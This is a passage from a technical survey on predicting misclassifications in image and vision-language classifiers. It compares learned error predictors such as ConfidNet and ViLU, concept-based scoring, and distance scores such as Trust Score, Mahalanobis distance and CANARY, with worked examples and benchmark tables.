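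The second part of ACR may guard against this. It creates artificial failures by swapping 32 to 256 of the features computed from one input type with those from the other. The label moves partly from the true class to an extra outlier class, in proportion to the number of features swapped, so swapping 64 features gives a target of 75% true class and 25% outlier. This resembles OpenMix but needs no outside images. At test time, the system ignores the extra class and uses ordinary MSP.

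The paper reports that its largest improvements over the best previous method, across all the datasets, were 1.6% in failure AUROC, 9.6% in AURC and 15.5% in the false positive rate at 95% recall. Typical gains were smaller.

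## Learned error predictors

A second model can learn to recognise a classifier's mistakes without changing the classifier. The small network that Rabanser and Papernot trained on penultimate features was a predictor of this kind. Building one takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained classifier so that its answers stay the same.
2. Run it on images with known labels and record which answers are right.
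3. Train a second model to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, usually from the classifier's internal features.
4. For each new image, use the second model's output as the confidence score.

A predictor that takes the features as input can use information missing from the logits, such as the third feature in the toy skin classifier. If the classifier were often wrong when that feature is large, the predictor could learn to give such images low scores. But it would need labelled examples of those errors, and there are none if no labelled image has a third feature above 1.

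### Input, target, loss and training data

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Input | class probabilities, internal features, the image itself |
| Target | right or wrong, the probability of the true class, the classifier's loss |
| Loss function | squared error, binary cross-entropy, a ranking loss |
| Training data | the classifier's own training set, held-out images, images altered to cause errors |

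The simplest input to a learned error predictor is the classifier's vector of class probabilities. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses this vector in a "gatekeeper" that flags likely errors. A second model, a set of decision trees, uses the same vector to sort the flagged errors into confusions within a broad group of classes and those between groups. Like Rel-U, such predictors can learn which classes the classifier tends to confuse, but they can't distinguish between two images with the same class probabilities.

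A model's internal features can help predict its errors, but not always. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) tested this on an object detector, which both locates and labels the objects in an image. Adding internal features to an error predictor improved its area under the precision-recall curve in 15 of 16 conditions. The features helped in all 16 conditions for duplicate detections and badly placed boxes, but in only two for objects with the wrong class label, the kind of error closest to a classifier's failures.

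A predictor can also use only the input to the model whose errors it predicts. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small network of this kind predicted which questions a vision-language model would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. Evidently, some difficult questions can be identified before the model answers. But without the model's answer, a predictor can only estimate how hard the question is.

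### True class probability

The obvious target is the failure label. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed a more detailed one, the true class probability (TCP). It is the softmax output for the correct class, whichever class the classifier predicts:

$$\text{TCP}(x, y) = p_y(x)$$

If a network assigns a photograph of a dog a probability of 70% for cat and 25% for dog, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.70 and the true class probability (TCP) is 0.25. The two are equal when the prediction is correct.

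For a classifier with $K$ classes, two thresholds follow from the fact that the outputs sum to one:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can beat the true class.
- If TCP is below $1/K$, the answer is wrong. The average output is $1/K$, so some other class must be above it.

Between the thresholds, the classifier's answer can be right or wrong. With three classes, a true class probability of 0.40 gives a right answer if the other two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but a wrong one if they are 0.45 and 0.15. With two classes, the thresholds coincide, so there is no uncertain range. With 1,000 classes, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice between the TCPs of right and wrong answers.

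This clean separation has little practical use by itself, because computing TCP requires the true label, and anyone with the label can check the prediction directly. TCP is useful only as a training target, so the method's success depends on how well a second model can estimate TCP from the image.

### ConfidNet

ConfidNet, the second model, takes the penultimate features, passes them through five layers and outputs an estimate $\hat{c}(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is the squared error

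$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{c}(x_i) - \text{TCP}(x_i, y_i)\right)^2$$

ConfidNet is trained in two stages. In the first, the classifier is frozen and only ConfidNet's own layers are trained. In the second, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the classifier's feature extractor, which is fine-tuned to estimate confidence. The classifier keeps the original, so its predictions don't change. This second stage uses a lower learning rate and turns off dropout to keep the copy from becoming too different from the original. Running two feature extractors roughly doubles the computation for each image.

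The journal version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), reports percentages averaged over five runs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Data and classifier | AUPR-Error: MSP / ConfidNet | Failure AUROC: MSP / ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3 / 59.7 | 97.3 / 97.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.1 / 45.5 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
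| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.2 / 48.6 | 92.9 / 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 48.4 / 53.7 | 91.2 / 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 85.9 / 87.2 |

ConfidNet beat MSP in every row, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points of AUROC. Part of the gain came from the second training stage, which raised AUPR-Error on CIFAR-100 from 71.3%, the same level as MSP, to 73.6%.

The large improvements on MNIST are based on very few errors. In the 2019 paper, the convolutional network's false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 5.56% with MSP to 3.33% with ConfidNet. Those percentages are consistent with a test set containing 90 failures, of which MSP accepted five and ConfidNet three. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) later lowered the rate to 2.22%, which would be one failure fewer, by changing the training to allow for the shortage of errors. The methods' developers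 reported all these numbers before Jaeger and colleagues independently tested ConfidNet.

### ViLU and vision-language models

ConfidNet was designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model such as CLIP can take a new list each time. The model converts the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", into vectors called embeddings. It then predicts the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. Applying softmax to the similarities gives probabilities, and the largest is the usual confidence score. This score is called maximum concept matching (MCM) and is the vision-language version of MSP.

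Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, argue that a failure predictor for such a model has to know the alternatives. An American Eskimo dog is easy to mistake for a Siberian husky, but only if "Siberian husky" is on the list. ViLU therefore joins three vectors:

- the image embedding $z$
- the text embedding of the predicted class
- a blend of all the candidate text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$, weighted according to the image

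The blend comes from cross-attention, which computes the weights $a_j$ from learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp\left((W_Q z)^\top (W_K t_j)/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left((W_Q z)^\top (W_K t_m)/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \text{blend} = \sum_j a_j\, W_V t_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the embeddings. Because the blend always has the same length, the predictor works with any number of classes. A four-layer network takes the three vectors as input and outputs a failure probability $u$, and the confidence score is $1-u$.

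ViLU learns from right-or-wrong labels. Its loss is binary cross-entropy with extra weight on failures:

$$-\left[w\, e \ln u + (1-e)\ln(1-u)\right], \qquad w = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\text{right answers in the batch}}{\text{wrong answers in the batch}}\right)$$

If 90% of answers in a batch are right, each failure counts 2.3 times as much as a correct answer. At 99%, it counts 4.6 times as much. This is a mild correction, since giving failures and correct answers equal total weight would require factors of 9 and 99.

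Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 13 datasets with class labels and three with free-text captions, where the model must pick the right caption from a batch. ViLU had the best failure AUROC on all 16. The table shows this score, in percent, on five of the datasets for ViLU, MCM and a ConfidNet-style loss predictor that reads only the image embedding.

| Dataset | MCM | Image-only predictor | ViLU |
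|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Flowers102 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| CC12M (captions) | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 |
| LAION-400M (captions) | 91.7 | 80.2 | 97.3 |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from giving the predictor the class CLIP chose. Adding that class's text embedding to the image embedding raised AUROC from 78.7% to 88.8%. The blend added only 0.7 points on ImageNet, but it raised AUROC from 88.9% to 95.2% on CC12M captions, where the alternatives change with every batch.

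These are large gains, but the comparison with MCM isn't quite fair because ViLU trained on labelled images from each dataset and MCM used none. A model that has learned from those labels what a container ship looks like can catch CLIP's mistaken "ocean liner" by, in effect, reclassifying the image. Anyone with that many labels could also use them to improve CLIP's answers. The case for ViLU is stronger when labels are scarce, and on ImageNet it needed about 2.5% of the training data to beat MCM.

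### Which target is better?

Corbière and colleagues found that TCP works better as a training target than right-or-wrong labels, while Lafon and colleagues found that right-or-wrong labels work better than the classifier's loss. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the settings differ and partly because TCP and the loss are different targets.

With unlimited data, right-or-wrong labels should win. A predictor trained on them with cross-entropy learns the chance that the answer is right, and Chow's rule says that ranking by this chance is optimal. A predictor trained on TCP with squared error learns the average TCP for images like $x$:

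$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TCP} \mid x] = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, p_k(x)$$

If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the average true class probability (TCP) is $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is DOCTOR's score and can misrank answers. If they are wrong, their errors carry over into the average. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.99 on one image, where its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and 0.60 on another, where the chance is 70%. The average TCPs are 0.60 and 0.54, so even a perfectly trained TCP predictor scores the first image higher, although the answer there is less likely to be right.

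The argument for TCP is therefore that it helps when there are few errors to learn from. If a classifier gets 49,950 of 50,000 training images right, the failure label is the same for all 49,950, whereas TCP also distinguishes the narrow successes from the easy ones. Corbière and colleagues give this explanation, and it fits the difference in settings. Their classifiers had already learned the training images and so made few errors on them, whereas CLIP made many, with an average accuracy of 62.7% on ViLU's 13 labelled datasets. Even on CIFAR-10, where Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, measured 88.9% accuracy for the same CLIP model, it would make roughly 5,500 errors on 50,000 training images.

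The evidence for TCP is thin, though. Its advantage in AUPR-Error was 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on SVHN. ConfidNet's score on CIFAR-10 was 49.9% in the 2019 paper and 53.7% in the five-run average, a larger difference than the one between targets. TCP also scored 1.6 points higher on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which every pixel counts as a prediction and errors are not scarce. This result doesn't fit the small-sample explanation, unless neighbouring pixels are so similar that they add little information.

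ViLU's evidence is stronger, but it compares right-or-wrong labels with a different training target. The labels cut the false positive rate at 95% recall from 30.4% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.4% to 48.4% on ImageNet. Lafon and colleagues describe the other target as the classifier's loss and count ConfidNet among the loss predictors. For an ordinary classifier the loss is $-\ln(\text{TCP})$, which has no upper limit, so a few terrible predictions can dominate the average. Suppose there are ten classes and two kinds of image. For the first kind, TCP is 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half. For the second, TCP is always 0.05, so the answer is always wrong. The average losses are 3.5 and 3.0, so a loss predictor would rank the second kind as more reliable. Average TCP would rank them correctly, at 0.45 for the first kind and 0.05 for the second.

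Both papers changed the loss function as well as the target, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Training an error predictor on each target, using the same classifier and varying the number of errors, would settle the question. Until then, right-or-wrong labels are the better default when there are thousands of errors on images the classifier hasn't trained on, and TCP is worth trying when there are only a few dozen.

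### Too few errors, and the wrong ones

The main weakness of this approach is the shortage of errors to learn from, since a better classifier makes fewer of them. The training errors that remain may also be unusual, such as mislabelled or very strange images, and the features of images the classifier has memorised can differ from those of new images. For both reasons, there can be a kind of distribution shift between the error predictor's training data and new images, even when both come from the same source.

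Training on held-out images solves the second problem but can make the first worse. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead of the training set. On MNIST, AUPR-Error fell from 59.7% to 38.2% with the simplest network and from 45.5% to 31.9% with the convolutional one. Both results were worse than MSP's, as was the result on SVHN. AUPR-Error fell by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on CIFAR-100.

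The error counts explain the pattern. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but 66.0% of the held-out ones. A held-out set of 5,000 images would contain about 1,700 errors, almost as many as in the whole training set, and they would be more typical of the errors the classifier makes on new images. On MNIST, accuracy was above 97% on both sets, so 6,000 held-out images would contain fewer than 180 errors.

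Even a very simple predictor can have too few errors to learn from. *ShiftGuard* fitted combinations of confidence signals on 1,000 images, of which the classifier got 76 wrong. Combining MSP with entropy brought no clear gain over MSP alone, and adding a feature distance made error detection worse.

Another response is to weight the few errors more heavily, as ViLU does. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) similarly accounts for the imbalance in its loss for learning TCP. Weighting keeps the correct answers from dominating training, but it doesn't add kinds of error that are missing from the data.

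### Producing errors on purpose

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, altered images to make the classifier fail more often. Their predictor, which they call a mentor, is a separate image network that takes the same image as input. It is trained both to imitate the classifier's probabilities and to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. Imitation gets most of the weight early in training, and the weight later shifts to predicting correctness.

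In one study, mentors (models that predict whether a classifier is wrong) were trained on ordinary images, images with mild corruptions such as blur or noise, or images with small adversarial changes, and each was tested on all three kinds. Mentors trained on adversarial images had the best average accuracy, and small adversarial changes worked better than large ones. A plausible reason is that a barely altered image that fools the classifier lies close to a boundary between classes, where natural errors also occur.

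The number of errors a mentor is trained on may matter as much as their kind. One of the classifiers was 97.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the 7,000 ordinary images available for training its mentor would contain about 210 errors. An attack can make the classifier get many of the other images wrong too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deliberately induced errors are useful for training a mentor, but weaker evidence that adversarial errors are more useful than other kinds.

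*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same method to CLIP but gives the predictor a different input. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, converts CLIP's features into a list of 49,152 numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts such as "acoustic guitar". The predictor takes the 300 largest and labels CLIP's answer as correct or as an error on a clean, corrupted or attacked image. On a mixture of all three kinds of image, its AUROC for detecting failures was 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 91.7% and 77.6% for Han and Zhang's best mentor.

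Replacing the concepts with CLIP's raw features lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 77.6%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the sparse concepts are essential. But the raw-feature version may have trained badly, because the concepts are computed from those same features, and Lafon and colleagues reached 96.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images using only an image embedding. The comparison also leaves out MCM, so it doesn't show how much the predictor adds to CLIP's own confidence.

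### Concepts instead of errors

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the shortage of errors by not training a predictor. Their method, ORCA, describes each class with $K$ visual concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. CLIP measures how well every concept of every class matches the image, and ORCA keeps the $K$ best matches. Confidence is high if these all come from one class and low if they come from several.

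The basic version's confidence is the share of the top $K$ concepts that belong to the predicted class. A refined version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. With $K=3$, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the predicted class is camel, the order camel, camel, horse gives a confidence of 0.78, and horse, camel, camel gives 0.56. The basic version gives 0.67 for both.

The gains were uneven. With one CLIP model on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the refined version lowered the false positive rate at 95% recall to 71.3%, from 80.2% with ordinary MSP. ORCA also uses the concepts to choose the class, which raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 41.1% to 50.0%, so the two methods were tested on different sets of errors. On ImageNet, the refined version's AUROC was 80.9%, against 80.8% for simply averaging each class's concept scores and taking MSP. On Ma and colleagues' mixture of clean,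 corrupted and attacked ImageNet images, ORCA's AUROC was only 60.5%. ORCA's more distinctive benefit is that it shows a person why an answer is doubtful. For example, it can show that a photo of a ship beside a road matches "four wheels".

### Tests on unseen shifts

A predictor trained on blurred images may learn to recognise blur rather than errors. Ma and colleagues used the same kinds of corruption and attack for training and testing, so their results don't show how well the method works on new kinds. Lafon and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they trained ViLU on ImageNet and applied it to ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and to ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. They also trained it on CC12M's captions and applied it to 12 other datasets. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% recall, in percent, where lower is better.

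| Trained on | Tested on | MCM | Image-only predictor | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 71.3 | 77.0 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 70.9 | 86.6 | 73.1 |
| CC12M | 12 other datasets (average) | 70.5 | 89.1 | 68.6 |

ViLU led MCM by 24 points on ImageNet and 17 on the similar photographs, but had no lead on the drawings. Its average lead across the 12 datasets was two points. Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU beat MCM on all 12, but in their results it did worse on four, including StanfordCars, where it accepted 84.1% of failures and MCM accepted 73.4%. ViLU had an advantage in these transfer tests because its predictor also received the MCM score as an input. The image-only predictor did far worse than MCM on both the drawings and the 12 datasets, so using a learned predictor can be worse than using MCM alone when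 the data change.

One way to limit this risk is to learn very few parameters. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* combines MSP with a score computed from the features and fits a single parameter, the weight between them, using only clean images. It then tests the combination on corrupted images, artistic renditions and photographs of objects in odd positions.

Another option is to collect a few labels from the new setting. With five labelled drawings per class, ViLU's false positive rate on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 73.1% to 54.4%, well below MCM's 70.9%. A clinic that starts receiving images from another hospital could do the same once the first biopsy results come back, but MSP would be the safer score until then.

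## Distance from the training data

A learned error predictor needs examples of errors, and an accurate classifier makes few. Distance scores avoid this problem because they only compare a new image's features with those of the labelled training images. A prediction is suspect if the features are far from those of every training image, or closer to another class than to the predicted one. For example, a distance score would flag the toy skin image with features (2, 1, 9), even though nobody has recorded an error on such an image.

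### Trust Score, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the Trust Score, a ratio of two distances:

$$\text{Trust Score}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than } \hat{y}(x)}{\text{distance to the predicted class } \hat{y}(x)}$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. The method first removes the examples in the sparsest regions of each class, because a single mislabelled image could otherwise make a wrong prediction look well supported.

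Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual examples with a summary of each class. Let $\phi(x)$ be the penultimate features and $\mu_c$ their mean over the training images of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely features spread around their class means in each direction, and all classes share it. The squared distance to class $c$ is

$$M_c^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

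Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an image by its distance to the closest class. They assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. The distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) rescale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from a test image to the $k$-th closest training image, whatever its class. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Like Mahalanobis distance, this score comes from OOD detection. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average AUROC for detecting OOD images was 94.6%, compared with 90.9%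 for MSP.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network has only two features, $u$ and $v$. Its four benign training images have features (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2). The four malignant ones form the same pattern 4 units to the right, at (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, −2) and (4, 2). Within each class, $u$ has a variance of 0.5 and $v$ a variance of 2, so the squared Mahalanobis distance to the benign class is $2u^2 + v^2/2$.

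Suppose also that the benign logit exceeds the malignant one by $16 - 8u$. This is the best possible rule if the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with these means and variances. With this rule, the network predicts "benign" for all three images below. The nearest-neighbour column uses $k = 1$ without rescaling.

| Image | Features | MSP | Trust Score | Squared Mahalanobis distance to benign | Nearest-neighbour distance |
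|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (0, 1) | above 0.999 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Borderline | (1.8, 0) | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Remote | (0, 8) | above 0.999 | 1.2 | 32 | 6.0 |

MSP gives the remote image the same confidence as the typical one, because the logits do not depend on $v$. All three distance scores identify the remote image as unusual. But the nearest-neighbour score rates the borderline image as the most familiar of the three, although the classifier has a 17% chance of being wrong about it. The borderline image lies close to a benign training example and not much farther from a malignant one.

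The distances also can't show whether the prediction for the remote image is wrong. A large $v$ might come from an unusual kind of lesion or just from poor lighting in the photograph.

### Why distance does badly on its own

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* tested these scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifted conditions. Of these, 75 are 15 corruptions at five severity levels each. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. The table gives the average failure AUROC, in percent, for three of the classifiers.

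| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Trust Score | 82.6 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |

MSP performed best on all three. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than random scores. Trust Score, the only one of the three distances that takes the predicted class into account, came closest to MSP.

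A misclassified image is not necessarily an unfamiliar one. Many errors occur near the boundary between two classes, where there may be plenty of training images on both sides. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses a simple two-class dataset to show that different measures detect boundary cases and unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the softmax output is high only along the boundary, while the density of training features is low everywhere away from the data.

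The other reason is that MSP already reflects the part of a distance that does bear on correctness, namely how much closer the image is to its predicted class than to the others. Lee and colleagues start from a known result: if the classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. In the two-feature example,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_{\text{malignant}}^2 - M_{\text{benign}}^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2(u-4)^2 - 2u^2\right) = 16 - 8u$$

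which is the gap between the logits. The term $v^2/2$ appears in both distances and cancels. Comparing the two distances therefore gives the same information as MSP, and all that a single distance adds is the typicality of $v$.

Real features are only roughly Gaussian, but an experiment in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* supports the same conclusion. On ViT-B/16, distance to the predicted class, used alone, had a failure AUROC 5.6 points higher than distance to the whole training set. When distance was combined with MSP, the advantage was only about 0.2 points on ViT-B/16 and similarly small on the other classifiers.

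A poor Gaussian fit is a less convincing explanation for the bad results. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of the feature vector varies far more in some networks than the Gaussian model allows. An image with a short vector then gets a small distance whatever it shows, so even a plain black image can appear close to the training data. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 consistently improved OOD detection across 44 ImageNet models. In the failure-prediction test, however, the same correction raised ViT-B/16's score only from 42.3% to 45.6% and lowered ConvNeXt-B's from 80.7% to 80.2%.

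Jiang and colleagues found that Trust Score beat the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets with few features, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On images, Trust Score offered little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a high Trust Score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. This guarantee is narrower than the name "Trust Score" suggests, because even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If it is right only 60% of the time on some kind of lesion, predictions with high Trust Scores can still be wrong about 40% of the time on those lesions.

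Adding a distance to MSP can make detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a distance to class centroids lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. *CAFD* (2026), by contrast, reports that distance features were among the most influential inputs to a learned fault detector, but it bases this on the size of the coefficients in a logistic regression, which is weaker evidence than comparing the detector with and without those features.

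### Features from a second network

Distance is more useful when it is measured on features that contain information the classifier's last layer has not extracted. Dong, Liu and colleagues tested this in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) with CLIP, which chooses a class by comparing the image with text. They passed 16 labelled images per class through a separate vision network, DINOv2, and averaged the features into a prototype for each class. Their confidence score is MSP plus the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class.

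Across ten datasets of specialised categories such as flowers and aircraft, failure AUROC averaged 82.2% for MSP, 77.2% for the similarity score and 87.0% for their sum. When the prototypes came from CLIP's own image features, the sum averaged 84.7%. So about half of the sum's gain over MSP came from comparing images with images, and the rest came from the second network.

As with ViLU, the labelled images could also improve the classifier's predictions. When Dong and colleagues used the prototypes to help choose the class, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.3%. On Flowers102, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 99.1% and AURC fell from 0.077 to 0.0005. Failure AUROC averaged 84.3% with the improved classifier, compared with 87.0% for the original, but most operators would accept slightly weaker detection in exchange for fewer errors.

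### CANARY

CANARY, the method introduced in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, uses only the classifier's own features. It tries to isolate the part of them that MSP ignores, in four steps:

1. Take the training images that the classifier gets right and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove those directions from every feature vector. What remains is the residual.
2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to the 100th closest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
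3. Convert this distance and MSP into percentiles, using validation images that the classifier gets right.
4. Combine the two percentiles with a single weight.

With $\mu$ the mean feature vector and the columns of $V$ the 512 main directions, the residual is

$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

The method removes the main directions because differences between classes account for much of the variation in the features, so MSP should already reflect those directions. The two-feature example fits this reasoning. Over all eight training images, $u$ has a variance of 4.5 and $v$ a variance of 2, so removing one main direction removes $u$ and leaves $v$. The benign training images have residuals between −2 and 2, the remote image has a residual of 8, and the borderline image has a residual of 0. The residual therefore catches the remote image, which MSP missed, but not the borderline image,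 which MSP catches.

CANARY uses nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian model because the distribution of the residuals depends on the network. The residuals are nearly Gaussian in ViT-B/16 but have heavier tails in the convolutional networks. Nearest neighbours scored within 0.6 points of the best Gaussian-type model on every network tested, and outperformed it on the networks with heavy-tailed residuals.

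For the percentiles, let $s_r$ be the share of correct validation images with a larger residual distance than the new image. If 99% of them have a distance no larger than the new image's, $s_r$ is 0.01. The MSP percentile $s_m$ works in the same way, with low values for low confidence. The final score is

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w) \ln s_r(x)$$

The weight $w$ is the value that maximizes failure AUROC on clean validation images. Suppose one image has $s_m = 0.40$ and $s_r = 0.50$, and another has $s_m = 0.50$ and a very unusual residual, with $s_r = 0.01$. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.91 and −0.89, so the second image still ranks slightly higher. With $w = 0.70$, they are −0.85 and −1.87, and the second image ranks much lower. At $w = 0.95$, the residual changes the ranking mainly when two images have nearly equal MSP.

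### Results in 385 conditions

The main experiment applied the 77 conditions to five ImageNet classifiers, giving 385 combinations, and compared CANARY with 19 other scores. On E-AURC, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 combinations and was the best of all 20 scores in 308. On failure AUROC, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 379 combinations and was never more than 0.02 points below it. Trust Score matched or beat MSP on AUROC in only 17 combinations and was as much as 13 points below it. The table gives averages over the 77 conditions.

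| Classifier | Weight on MSP | Failure AUROC: MSP / CANARY | E-AURC: MSP / CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 85.37% / 85.45% | 0.0582 / 0.0578 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 83.89% / 84.01% | 0.0823 / 0.0813 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 82.98% / 83.77% | 0.0742 / 0.0666 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 85.31% / 85.76% | 0.0614 / 0.0569 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 83.18% / 84.06% | 0.0875 / 0.0780 |

The 382 wins are not independent, because 75 of the 77 conditions for each classifier are altered copies of the same photographs. The design also makes large losses unlikely, since $w = 1$ would reproduce MSP's ranking exactly and two of the five weights are 0.95. Still, the weights came from clean images alone, and the gains carried over to every kind of shift tested.

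The comparison with other distances is less informative than the number of baselines suggests, because the paper tested most of them without MSP. The results therefore don't show how well Trust Score, for instance, would do if it were combined with MSP using the same percentiles and a tuned weight. The paper did combine MSP in this way with another feature-based score, which measures how badly a compressed version of the features reproduces the original. That combination did worse than MSP alone in six of eight cases, so the choice of distance matters as well as the careful weighting.

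Removing the main directions, however, seems to matter very little. Varying the share removed between 0% and 90% changed the combined AUROC by at most 0.21 points on any of the five classifiers. According to the paper, any class differences left in the residual duplicate MSP and so don't affect the combination. That is plausible, but it also means that someone could skip the first step and lose almost nothing except some savings in storage.

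Measuring distance to the predicted class is more likely to be necessary. On ImageNet-A, this distance improved on MSP for every classifier, whereas distance to the whole training set made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16.

CANARY's conservative approach can also limit its gains. On ObjectNet, a separate set of everyday objects in unusual positions, plain Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on Swin-B, with a failure AUROC of 80.2% against 79.4%. CANARY reached 80.9%, and a variant of Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the overall training mean reached 82.2%. But across the 77 other conditions on ViT-B/16, the same variant averaged 50.4%, no better than chance. An operator who doesn't know what shift to expect therefore has good reason to prefer CANARY, because its gain is steadier, though smaller.

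### What a small gain is worth

On ViT-B/16, CANARY raised average AUROC by 0.08 points. Out of 10,000 correct predictions, an average of 1,455 would rank below each failure, down from 1,463. On EfficientNet-B4, that average would fall from 1,682 to 1,594. AUGRC translates more directly into silent failures. Averaged over all coverages, CANARY would prevent about one silent failure per 5,000 images on ViT-B/16 and one per 500 on EfficientNet-B4.

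The method also needs little memory and computation. For ImageNet and ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image takes an extra 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card. However, the method requires access to the network's features and training images, which users of a model behind a commercial interface usually lack.

The operator can estimate the benefit before deployment, because CANARY's gains were largest where MSP ranked clean images worst. For example, on two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning, MSP had a clean AUROC of 87.8% and 86.5%, and CANARY's average gains under shift were 0.08 and 0.42 points, respectively. The extra components are hardly worth maintaining if the tuned weight is 0.95, but they may be if it is 0.70.

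But a network on which MSP ranks badly might also benefit from the logit margin or from Cattelan and Silva's repaired logits, and CANARY's 19 baselines include neither. Until someone compares these two simpler scores with a residual distance on the same networks, it makes sense to try them first and then check whether the distance still adds anything.

### Typical of the wrong class

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* acknowledges that CANARY can't detect a confident error on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. It says this should affect only some of the hard images, and CANARY did do slightly better than MSP even on ImageNet-A. But with ViT-B/16, failure AUROC rose only from 68.4% to 68.7%, so detecting errors on that dataset remained difficult.

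In the two-feature example, such an error would be a malignant lesion with features (0, 1). Its MSP would be above 0.999, its Trust Score would be 3.2, and its residual would be ordinary. A benign lesion with the same features would get the same scores, so no threshold on any of these scores could accept one lesion and refer the other.

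## Agreement between models and under small input changes

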